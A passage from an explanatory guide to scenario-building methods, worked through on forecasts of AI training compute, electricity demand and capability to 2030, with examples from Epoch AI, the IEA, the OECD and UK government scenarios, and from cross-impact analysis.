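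This example uses five factors, with invented scores for how strongly one affects another. Export rules affect chip supply (2). Chip supply affects investment (2), the length of training runs (1) and the size of the largest run (3). Investment affects chip supply (3) and the size of the largest run (2). The length of runs affects the size of the largest run (3), which in turn affects investment (1) because an impressive model attracts money. A factor's influence is the total of the scores it gives, and its dependence is the total it receives.

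| Factor | Direct influence | Dependence | Two-step influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Investment | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Length of runs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Export rules | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Size of the largest run | 1 | 8 | 5 |

The last column measures influence through chains of two links. Export rules score 2 on chip supply, which has a direct influence of 6, so their two-step influence is 2 × 6 = 12. Export rules have less direct influence than the length of runs, but four times as much two-step influence. Godet's method extends this to longer and longer chains by repeatedly multiplying the table of scores by itself until the ranking stops changing.

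A factor with high influence and low dependence makes a good driver for a branch, because the forecaster can assume a value for it and work out what follows. A factor with high dependence, such as the largest run here, is better calculated from the other factors.

The method is good at finding neglected factors, but its totals look more exact than they are. The arithmetic treats a score of 3 as three times the effect of a score of 1, although the scores don't mean that. If the group splits chip supply into processors and memory, everything that affects both gets extra points even though nothing in the world has changed. The scores also leave out how uncertain each factor is, so the group has to judge that separately.

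### Epoch AI's four limits

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030 under each of four limits. It applied the rule that the scarcest input determines how large the run can be.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW) for one run spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
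| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | The least time needed for steps that must happen one after another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit. Growth of 4× a year would also lead to runs of that size by then. The study did not consider whether anyone would pay for one.

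The power estimate depends heavily on one input, the growth rate of US data centre capacity. Epoch AI put that capacity at about 40 GW in 2024 and projected up to 90 GW by 2030, at 15% growth a year. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. One company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single run, which gives about 8 GW. Because AI gets what is left over, a small percentage change in total capacity causes a much larger percentage change in the power available for AI. Epoch AI thought that growth of 10% to 30% a year was achievable. If other uses still take 60 GW, six years at those rates leave between 11 and 133 GW for AI, or about 3 to 35 GW for one run, which covers most of the published range.

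Data has the widest range because developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset, so compute rises with the square of the data. A fifty-fold range in tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in FLOP. Most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the answer, since a dataset big enough for a run of 10³² FLOP doesn't help when power limits the run to 10³⁰.

The same ranges can screen drivers for the running example. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth of 256× gives a 2030 run of about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The low estimate for power would make that run 6.4 times smaller, the low estimate for data 2.1 times smaller, and the low estimate for chips 1.3 times smaller. Latency doesn't need a branch, because even its low estimate is above the high estimate for power.

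Comparing the limits one by one still makes a given run look more feasible than it is. Suppose the run has a 50% chance of getting enough power, and an 85% chance each of getting enough chips and enough data. If these are independent, the chance of getting enough of all three is only 36%. Epoch AI's simulation accounted for this and also assumed that some limits move together, for example because heavy investment in chips tends to bring investment in power.

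Two years later, some of the inputs can be checked against what has happened. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which together imply that the computing power of chips produced would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. According to its *AI scaling* page, the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is within that range.

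The central path for power now looks low. It implied about 8 GW for AI in the United States by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page puts AI's worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts in July 2026. If about half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumed in a separate forecast, the American figure is at least 10 GW. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

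Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, reached much the same conclusion about scaling but was less worried about data, because developers increasingly use compute to generate training data for reasoning. One of its figures also makes chips look more important. A frontier training run was using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, whereas the 2024 study allowed the largest run up to about 26%. If installed capacity keeps growing 2.3× a year and training runs keep growing 4× to 5×, the share would reach 26% in three to four years, after which growth in runs would have to slow.

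Power remained a concern. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's April 2025 estimate that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW if trends continued. Epoch AI has also looked at limits outside the original four. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger data centres take longer to build, and gives four to five years for one planned by Meta. In August 2026, Epoch AI examined financing and judged it unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A forecaster who had fixed the list of drivers in 2024 would have missed both lead times and financing.

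In the example, it makes sense to treat chips, power and construction as one driver, growth in training compute, because a shortage of any of them has the same effect on the largest training run. A power company would want to separate them. Algorithmic efficiency and data are the other two drivers.

### Setting low and high values

Each driver now needs a low and a high value, and the forecaster should say what "low" and "high" mean. Percentiles are one way to do this. If the low value is the 10th percentile and the high value is the 90th, the outcome should fall outside the range one time in five. Epoch AI set the inputs to its 2024 study this way, using its researchers' guesses for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A branch that puts two independent drivers at or below their 10th percentiles has a 1% chance of occurring, which is easy to forget when each value looks moderate on its own.

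Past extremes can also supply the range. For a four-year forecast, the forecaster should use the slowest and fastest four-year periods in the record, because repeating the fastest single year four times would exaggerate the range. But twelve years of data contain only three separate four-year periods. If the next period is drawn from the same process as n earlier ones, the chance that it falls outside all of them is 2 ÷ (n + 1). With three periods, that is 50%. Reducing it to 10% takes nineteen periods, and the record for AI is far shorter than that.

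Forecasters have to fill the gap with expert judgement, ideally tied to something observable. When Epoch AI projected how many large models developers will release by 2030, it based its conservative and aggressive cases on historical variation, current spending on AI and possible bottlenecks. Asking experts for the low and high values before the central one helps, because people who start with a best guess tend not to move far enough from it.

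Forecast ranges are usually too narrow, often because the forecaster has allowed for uncertainty about past growth but not for a change in the growth rate. If squared errors are twice as large as predicted, as in Farmer and Lafond's test, a range meant to contain 80% of outcomes will contain only about 64%, assuming normally distributed errors. Widening the range by a factor of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale would correct for this.

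A range that is too narrow also distorts the choice of drivers. If the forecaster had used Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year for training compute instead of 3× to 6×, the high result in the sensitivity test would have been only five times the low one, rather than sixteen times. A similar mistake about data could lead a forecaster to drop a driver that deserved a branch.

A forecaster can check a range by supposing that it is 2030 and the true value fell outside it, then explaining why. If a convincing explanation comes quickly, the range should be wider. For algorithmic efficiency, one readily available explanation is that four years could pass without another jump like the switch to transformers. A forecaster who accepts this might lower the bottom of the range from 2× to 1.5× a year, which reduces the low result for 2030 from 4,096 to 1,296.

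## Combining driver settings into a small set of branches

Three drivers, each with a low, central and high value, can combine in 27 ways. One combination is the main projection, and few readers would work through the other 26. A forecaster therefore writes up perhaps three to five, and the choice limits which questions readers can use the forecast to answer. Forecasters commonly build the set in one of four ways, and recent work on AI and its electricity use includes an example of each.

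### Side cases around a reference case

The method that takes the least work is to keep the main projection and rerun it with different assumptions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) did this for data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 IEA report, projects that data centres' worldwide electricity use will rise from 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. This Base Case rests mainly on the industry's near-term projections of server shipments. It reaches about 1,200 TWh in 2035, the year for which the IEA compares the other cases.

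| Case | What differs from the Base Case | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | About 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, a more resilient supply chain, more flexibility in where data centres go and how they get power | Over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Faster efficiency gains in software, hardware and infrastructure | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, a tight supply chain | About 700 TWh |

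Only High Efficiency is a side case in the strict sense. The agency left demand for AI and other digital services unchanged and varied only how much electricity they need, so the whole gap of about 230 TWh is the effect of efficiency. The main attraction of side cases is that they isolate the effect of one driver. Readers can also combine them roughly: if the same percentage saving applied in Lift-Off, electricity use in 2035 would be about 1,370 TWh instead of 1,700.

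It is doubtful that people would use the same amount of AI however little electricity it took. If greater efficiency led them to use 24% more, the saving would disappear. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the energy needed per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Meanwhile, people have taken up video generation and other uses that can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Efficiency may not have caused these new uses, but the assumption of fixed demand is hard to defend when efficiency and uses are both changing this fast.

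Lift-Off and Headwinds each change several drivers at once, so the totals don't show how much of the 1,700 TWh comes from adoption and how much from supply. The agency had reason to bundle the drivers, because faster adoption alone will hardly raise electricity use if a shortage of servers or grid connections is holding back construction. Similarly, extra chips don't enlarge a training run that is short of power.

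Bundling driver settings limits which combinations the set can show. Lift-Off combines strong adoption with adequate supply, while Headwinds combines weak adoption with supply bottlenecks. The following year brought strong adoption and tight supply, a combination that none of the three alternative cases includes. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue, while bottlenecks in energy equipment and advanced chip manufacturing got worse. Electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projections, perhaps because strong adoption raised demand while the bottlenecks held it back.

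The update raised the main projection for 2030 only slightly, from 945 to 950 TWh. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, the only significant revision was to scale back the Lift-Off branch in the near term, because of physical limits on construction. Someone who followed only the main projection would have missed this change. The agency still thinks that use after 2030 could be higher than it had projected.

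The *World Energy Outlook 2026* gives the latest figure for 2030, 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This figure is from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario and may not be directly comparable with the earlier Base Case.

### Graded rates of progress

The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stalled to accelerating AI progress. Hobbs and colleagues made each scenario concrete with a rule for METR's time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, up to mid-2030. That horizon had been doubling about every seven months for software tasks.

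The third column below shows the results of applying the rules over 56 months (eight doublings at the old rate) if the first doubling takes seven months. The last column has the OECD's own figures.

| Class | Rule | Growth in 56 months | Coding tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stops growing | 2× | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 25× | 2 days |
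| Progress Continues | Each doubling takes as long as the last | 256× | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 40,000× | Over a month |

In the second class, n doublings take 7 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3ⁿ⁻¹) months, so there is time for about 4.7 of them. (The OECD's coding figures appear to count a day as 24 hours of work. If so, 24 days is about 72 ordinary working days.)

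The rule for acceleration can't be extended far. Any number of doublings takes less than 70 months in total, because 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 70, so by 70 months the rule gives an infinitely long task. The rule works for a forecast that ends in mid-2030, but extending the forecast to 2032 would require a different one.

Four ordered classes are easy to explain, and an official can quickly ask how a policy would fare in each. Hobbs and colleagues give a historical precedent for every class. For instance, the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. The precedents show that technologies can follow any of the four patterns, but they don't help predict which one AI will follow.

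Grading by speed can put quite different causes in the same class. Under Progress Slows, Hobbs and colleagues mention weaker gains from larger models, falling investment, shortages of energy and data, public caution and government policy. If larger models stop improving much, effective compute could keep growing for a while with little benefit, whereas a chip shortage would slow its growth immediately. A power company would want to know which of these was happening, but Progress Slows covers both.

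Variants partly meet this objection. Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, and give each class two variants with a different mix of scores. "Simple Robots" is Progress Slows with the two physical abilities raised from 2 to 3 and the other scores unchanged. "Forgetful AI" is Progress Continues with memory lowered from 4 to 3. They also lowered social interaction and problem solving by a point each, because both depend on remembering context. Forgetful AI is the more useful model for other forecasters because it carries a change in one ability through to the others that depend on it. However, the variants change AI's abilities and leave the causes bundled together.

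The lowest class has a coding time horizon of 4 hours in 2030, but the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the horizon had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than they described. A forecaster who uses graded classes should therefore expect to reset the starting point often, especially for a class that assumes almost no change.

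### Crossed uncertainties with a consistency test

Two futures with equally capable AI can differ in who controls it and how safely it works. The UK Government Office for Science built its scenarios to show such differences. In 2023 it chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

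To reduce the number, the office used **general morphological analysis**. Experts take the outcomes two at a time and ask whether they could occur together. If they couldn't, the experts discard every combination that contains both. Five axes form ten pairs, each with four pairs of outcomes, so the experts make 40 judgements. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes 2³ = 8 combinations, because the other three axes can each take either outcome.

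Later exclusions often remove fewer, because some of their eight have already gone. Suppose the experts rule out these four pairs, which are invented for illustration:

| Pair ruled out | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Low capability with heavy use | 24 |
| Heavy use with poor safety | 20 |
| Poor safety with close cooperation | 16 |
| Close cooperation with access limited to a few firms | 13 |

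The Government Office for Science's own analysis also left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of this first edition, scores the results from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
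|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

This method reveals futures that a forecaster starting from a reference case would probably miss. For example, the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combines the highest capability with low use, although people might naturally assume that better AI is always used more. The method can also leave a record of which combinations the experts rejected, so others can dispute particular judgements.

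The final vote needs as much scrutiny as the consistency test. Cooperation never scores above 3, so none of the five scenarios shows a closely cooperating world. The office left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers. That is reasonable for testing policies, but it makes the set a poor guide to the range of likely outcomes.

Voting on scenarios one by one may also fail to produce a varied set, because variety depends on how the chosen scenarios differ from each other. Thirteen candidates can form 1,287 sets of five. One simple check is to add up the differences between two scenarios' scores, giving a distance of at most 20. Unpredictable Advanced AI and the "Wild West" are only 5 apart, and so are AI Disrupts the Workforce and the Knife's Edge. Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disappoints are 13 apart. A forecaster limited to three branches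 could use these distances to decide which scenarios to drop.

A more basic limit of the consistency test is that three outcomes can be impossible together even when every two of them are compatible. Suppose that training compute grows fast while spending on training and the price of computing both stay flat. Compute can grow fast on a flat budget if prices fall, or at flat prices if spending rises, and spending and prices can both stay flat if compute doesn't grow. All three outcomes can't occur together, because a flat budget at flat prices buys no additional compute, but a pairwise test would keep the combination.

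Excluding pairs of driver settings can also discard too much. Excluding a single pair removes a quarter of the 32 combinations, and experts may call a pair implausible because it is unfamiliar. Forecasters should exclude only pairs that conflict for a stated reason, and keep unlikely pairs for the final selection.

With so few combinations, the test doesn't save effort, since it takes 40 judgements to screen 32 combinations. It becomes worthwhile on a larger grid. The 2026 edition has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A full test would take 375 judgements (15 pairs of axes with 25 pairs of scores each), and each excluded pair of scores would remove up to 625 combinations.

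The Government Office for Science says the 2026 edition uses the same methodology as the first, but its account of the update mentions no new pairwise test, shortlist or vote. The office reviewed the uncertainties, gathered new evidence and rewrote all the scenarios. It kept many of the earlier themes and added one scenario with new themes, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. Experts then tested the results through workshops and peer review. The five scenarios therefore seem to come from the earlier set and editorial judgement rather than from a systematic reduction of 15,625 combinations. They may be coherent, but their selection doesn't show that the missing combinations failed a test.

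One missing combination is high capability with low adoption. The office acknowledges that it could happen, for example if legal or organisational barriers persist, but the 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption.

The 2026 edition also borrows from the graded approach, sorting its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Two scenarios fall in each of the first two groups and one in the last. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, organisations limit what AI systems may do on their own, and defences against misuse mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best, and misuse is widespread. A scale of AI progress alone would not distinguish the two scenarios, though a security ministry would need very different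 plans for them.

### Branching from a shared path

A forecaster can also tell one story up to a certain point and then split it, whereas the branches in the approaches so far mostly describe the world at the end date. *AI 2027* splits one story into two endings, and *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives each of its five scenarios two endings. In one of these scenarios, Plateau, AI models are getting smarter by 2026 but still fail at basic reasoning, and a shortage of data limits progress. American investment stalls, Europe builds on openly available models, and by 2027 attention moves to smaller and cheaper models that run locally.

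Because the two endings of a scenario have the same history, a reader can trace any difference between them to what happens at the split. This is useful for decisions with a known date, such as a power company's commitment to a substation in 2028. The company can put the split in that year and see what each outcome would mean for it. The format also allows a question to appear on only one branch. Whether developers respond to a chip shortage with smaller runs or longer ones matters only on a branch where chips run short, but a crossed grid would include the question everywhere.

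A branching story also has the advantage of showing the order of events, whereas a grid can show weak investment and scarce chips together without showing which came first. If investors pull out first, chip makers cancel new plants. If chips run short first, prices may rise and attract more investment. The two sequences can lead to quite different amounts of computing power by 2030.

The drawback is that both endings depend on the shared path. The ten endings have only five histories between them, so they cover less than their number suggests. In Plateau, an American investment slump comes before the split, and so far it hasn't happened. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise by another 75% in 2026. A slump could still come, but if it doesn't, neither ending can happen as written. Two separately written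 scenarios would be less likely to fail together.

Branching scenarios are also hard to compare if each tracks different variables. The Centre for Future Generations dealt with this by tracking the same parameters in all its scenarios, such as compute availability and competition between organisations. A forecaster who does the same can put the endings into one table, provided the parameters have values and dates as well as descriptions.

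When to split the branches depends partly on arithmetic, because a late split leaves them little time to diverge. If one branch doubles a quantity each year and the other quadruples it, they differ by a factor of 16 four years after the split but only by a factor of 4 after two.

### The slow-compute case

The running example needs a branch in which training compute grows more slowly. As a side case, it takes one line. Training compute grows 2× a year instead of 4×, algorithmic efficiency still grows 3× a year, and the response rule gives

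(2 × 3)⁴ = 16 × 81 = 1,296 times the 2026 level.

That is one-sixteenth of the main projection's 20,736. The 2× is another round number chosen for easy arithmetic. It is a severe assumption because it falls below the assumption record's range of 3× to 6×, and slightly below the 2.3× a year by which the world's installed AI computing power has been growing. For the largest run to grow this slowly, either installed computing power would have to grow more slowly or the run would have to use a smaller share of it. The branch is therefore more useful for testing a plan than for showing a typical low outcome.

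Readers also need to see the driver settings beside the result, because other settings give exactly the same ratio. The last column starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest known training run.

| What slows | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Effective compute in 2030 | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 2× a year | 3× a year | 1,296× | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
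| Both | 3× a year | 2× a year | 1,296× | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Efficiency only | 4× a year | 1.5× a year | 1,296× | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The middle row shows what a graded "slow progress" class might look like, with both drivers at the low end of their ranges. Reporting only the effective compute makes these three futures look identical, although the largest run is sixteen times bigger in the last row than in the first and would need noticeably more electricity.

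The timing of the slowdown also matters, so a forecaster should give its date along with the new growth rate. If the branch follows the main projection until 2028 and only then drops to 2× a year, effective compute grows 12² × 6² = 5,184 times by 2030, four times as much as in the side case.

A consistency test would check whether efficiency can keep growing at 3× a year while training compute grows at only 2×, which can't be determined from the side case's arithmetic. Hobbs and colleagues are uncertain how far rapid progress in algorithms depends on continued growth in compute. If efficiency growth also fell to 2× a year, effective compute would grow 256 times by 2030 instead of 1,296.

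## Methods for drivers that depend on one another

Two drivers depend on each other in a forecast if learning how one turned out would change what the forecaster expects of the other. For example, algorithmic efficiency and compute are dependent if learning that compute grew slowly would change how fast the forecaster expects algorithmic efficiency to improve. Ignoring dependence usually makes the forecast range too narrow or too wide, and it can produce branches that are very unlikely.

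### Four kinds of dependence

Two drivers may have a **common cause**. When investors put more money into AI, developers buy more chips and hire more researchers, so training compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow faster, while a recession would slow the growth of both.

One driver may also affect another. On an experience curve, for example, the cost of solar panels falls as more of them are produced.

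In **substitution**, people turn to one thing because another is scarce or expensive. Cable makers use more aluminium when copper prices rise. A developer who can't get enough chips may work harder on methods that need fewer of them.

Drivers under a **shared limit** compete for the same supply. Electric cars and grid batteries both use lithium, so when mines can't produce enough for both, building more of one means building less of the other.

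The first two kinds usually make drivers rise and fall together, while substitution and shared limits tend to push them in opposite directions. A shared limit can also make drivers move together when its size is uncertain. Uncertainty about the total lithium supply, for example, can make cars and grid batteries rise or fall together, because more lithium helps both.

A slowdown in compute can speed up or slow down efficiency gains, depending on its cause. If export rules cut off a well-funded developer's chips, its researchers have a strong reason to do more with the chips they have, so efficiency may improve faster. If investors leave, the developer loses both chips and researchers, so efficiency may improve more slowly. A branch called "compute slows" should therefore state the cause of the slowdown.

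### What dependence does to a range

In the main projection, training compute grows by a factor of 256 over four years and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 81. On a log10 scale, where each unit is a factor of ten, these are 2.41 and 1.91. They add up to 4.32, the logarithm of the combined factor of 20,736. Suppose that the standard deviations of the two four-year figures are 0.6 and 0.5 on this scale. These two values are invented for the example and don't come from the assumption record.

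**Correlation**, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. The variance of the total is

0.6² + 0.5² + 2ρ × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.61 + 0.6ρ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | 90% range, as a factor either way | Effective compute in 2030 |
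|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.44 | 5 | 4,000× to 108,000× |
| 0 | 0.78 | 19 | 1,100× to 400,000× |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 47 | 440× to 970,000× |

The median is 20,736 in every row, so a forecaster who looks only at the main projection won't notice the problem. The extremes change a good deal. The chance that both drivers fall at or below their 10th percentiles rises from 1% when they are independent to almost 5% when their correlation is 0.7.

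Correlation also changes the central estimate for a branch. In the slow-compute case, training compute grows 16× over four years instead of 256×, which is 1.2 lower on the log scale. With a correlation of 0.7, the forecaster should expect efficiency to fall short by 0.7 × (0.5 ÷ 0.6), or 0.58, for each unit that compute falls short. The expected efficiency shortfall is therefore 0.70, a factor of five. Efficiency then grows 16× instead of 81×, or about 2× a year, and effective compute grows 256× instead of 1,296×. This adjustment suits a forecaster who knows only that compute has slowed, but one who knows that export rules caused the slowdown has reason to make a smaller adjustment, or none.

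The correlation is hard to estimate well from past data. If ten yearly observations show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.13 to 0.92, and the 90% range for the total could then span anything from a factor of 23 to a factor of 59. Measurement can also create a correlation. For example, Ho and colleagues credited better methods with whatever progress extra compute didn't explain, so overestimating the contribution of compute would lead them to underestimate the contribution of methods. The forecaster therefore has to rely on reasoning about causes, and should show the result for at least two correlations.

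### Cross-impact analysis

A single correlation can't represent a dozen events that affect each other in different ways. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed **cross-impact analysis** for these cases in 1966. It began as a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event on a card happened. If it did, they turned the card over and changed the probabilities of other events by the amounts printed on the back.

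Gordon and Hayward programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968, so that a computer could play the game many times. They expressed the effects as scores from −10 to +10. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes a later form that uses probabilities throughout:

1. List the events that could matter by a given year. Most studies use 10 to 40.
2. Estimate the probability of each event.
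3. For each pair, estimate the new probability of the second event if the first occurs, and then do the same in the other direction.
4. Check that the estimates can all be true together.
5. Have a computer pick an event at random and draw a random number to decide whether it occurs.
6. Adjust the probabilities of the other events and repeat step 5 until every event is settled.
7. Run the whole procedure many times. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its new probability.

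In step 2, the experts can judge each event in isolation or with the other events in mind. If they judge it in isolation, the runs produce a new estimate that accounts for the links. If they consider the other events, the final probabilities should be close to the initial ones, and a large gap suggests that their judgements conflict or that the pairs leave something out.

The adjustment in step 6 uses odds, which are the probability that an event occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4, and the occurrence of another event would raise it to 0.7. The odds go from 0.67 to 2.33, so the program multiplies them by 3.5. If another event with the same effect also occurs, the program multiplies the odds by 3.5 again, and the probability becomes 0.89. Adding 0.3 each time would raise the probability to 1, and a third such event would take it above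 1.

#### Checking the estimates

Let A be the opening of a large chip plant by 2029, and let B be the completion of a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. An expert gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, with both events in mind, and thinks that B would have a probability of 0.7 if A occurred. The overall probability of B has to be the average over the two possibilities for A:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

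0.4 = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × P(B given not A)

P(B given not A) must therefore be 0.1. If the expert thinks the run would still have a 30% chance without the plant, one of the other numbers is wrong. Keeping 0.7 and 0.3, for example, would raise the overall probability of B to 0.5.

The same equation limits the expert's estimate of the probability of B given A to at most 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, because a higher value would require a negative probability of B without A. Gordon recommends checking every estimate against such limits, and considers one of the method's main benefits to be what experts learn while resolving the conflicts.

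Estimates can fall within these limits and still contradict each other. The probabilities of A given B and of B given A must also imply the same probability that both events happen. In the example, that probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the probability of A given B must be 0.35 ÷ 0.4 = 0.875.

Gordon's own example from the chemical industry fails this further test. It gives a 20% chance that returns on conventional research will decline and a 25% chance that chemists will do much of their research on computers. If returns decline, the chance of computer-based research rises to 50%, which implies a 10% chance of both. But if computer-based research becomes common, the chance of declining returns drops to 5%, which implies only a 1.25% chance of both.

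The two judgements make sense as statements about causes, since poor returns push companies towards computers, which then improve the returns. The trouble comes from the question "If this event occurs, what is the new probability of that one?", which doesn't specify the order of the events. Experts who answer it as a question about causes give numbers that don't work as ordinary conditional probabilities. Adding dates to the question would help.

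The random order in step 5 causes another problem. When Gordon made computer research certain and ran the illustration again, the probability of declining returns fell from 20% to only 13%, although the stated judgement was that it would fall to 5%. This is probably because, in about half the runs, the program decided whether returns declined before computer research could affect them, so the result was close to 12.5%, the average of 20% and 5%. The same averaging matches his other test results to within about a percentage point. An analyst who wants to measure the full effect of an event should make the program decide that event first.

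### Cross-impact balances

Experts often know that one development helps another but cannot put a probability on it. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's **cross-impact balances**, published in 2006, therefore use rough scores. According to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page from ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart centre where the method originated, such methods suit topics where people understand the links only qualitatively and there are too many to think through unaided.

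In cross-impact balance analysis, each driver has a few possible states. Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores may come from literature reviews, consultations or what the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls "experienced estimation". The institute uses the method to model how several global systems affect one another.

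Here is a small example with invented scores. Each row shows the effect of one state on the states in the columns.

| | Investment rises | Investment flat | Chips grow fast | Chips grow slowly | Efficiency fast | Efficiency slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment rises** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Investment flat** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Chips grow fast** | +2 | −2 | | | 0 | 0 |
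| **Chips grow slowly** | −2 | +2 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Efficiency fast** | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Efficiency slow** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | | |

The forecaster tests a combination by adding up the scores in each column across the rows for its three states. According to *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a combination is consistent if every driver's chosen state has the highest total, or ties for the highest, among that driver's states.

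One combination has flat investment, slow chip growth and slow efficiency gains. Flat investment gets +2 from slow chip growth and +1 from slow efficiency gains, a total of +3, while rising investment gets −3, so flat investment passes. Slow chip growth also passes, by +2 to −2. Slow efficiency gains fail because they get −1, while fast efficiency gains get −1 from flat investment and +2 from slow chip growth, a total of +1. The whole combination therefore fails, because with these scores scarce chips encourage developers to improve efficiency more than flat investment discourages them.

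Only two of the eight combinations pass. In one, all three drivers do well. In the other, investment is flat and chip growth is slow, but efficiency improves fast. The second resembles the slow-compute case, so the scores support keeping efficiency growth at 3× a year.

That support depends on a single score. The +2 from slow chip growth to fast efficiency reflects a judgement that efficiency gains substitute for chips. Someone who thinks researchers need chips for experiments might instead give fast efficiency −1 and slow efficiency +1. The all-slow combination then passes, and the one with fast efficiency fails. If fast efficiency gets +1 and slow efficiency −1, the totals tie and both combinations pass. This shows the forecaster which judgement to investigate before writing the branch.

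In this method, flat investment hinders fast efficiency, but a third driver outweighs that effect. The pairwise test in morphological analysis would instead have experts accept or reject flat investment and fast efficiency as a pair, without considering the third driver.

The forecaster can also use an inconsistent combination to explore what might happen next, by switching every driver to its favoured state and repeating until nothing changes. If everything starts out going slowly, efficiency switches to fast and the process stops. Some combinations never settle. If investment rises while chips and efficiency go slowly, all three switch, then all three switch back at the next step. This cycle may indicate boom and bust, or it may only reflect the assumption that every driver reacts at the same speed.

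#### Testing published climate scenarios

Climate researchers have used cross-impact balances to check the widely used scenarios in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report projected greenhouse gas emissions based on four main storylines about population, economic growth, technology and other conditions. The researchers scored how those conditions affect one another, and a computer ranked a very large number of combinations of conditions by consistency.

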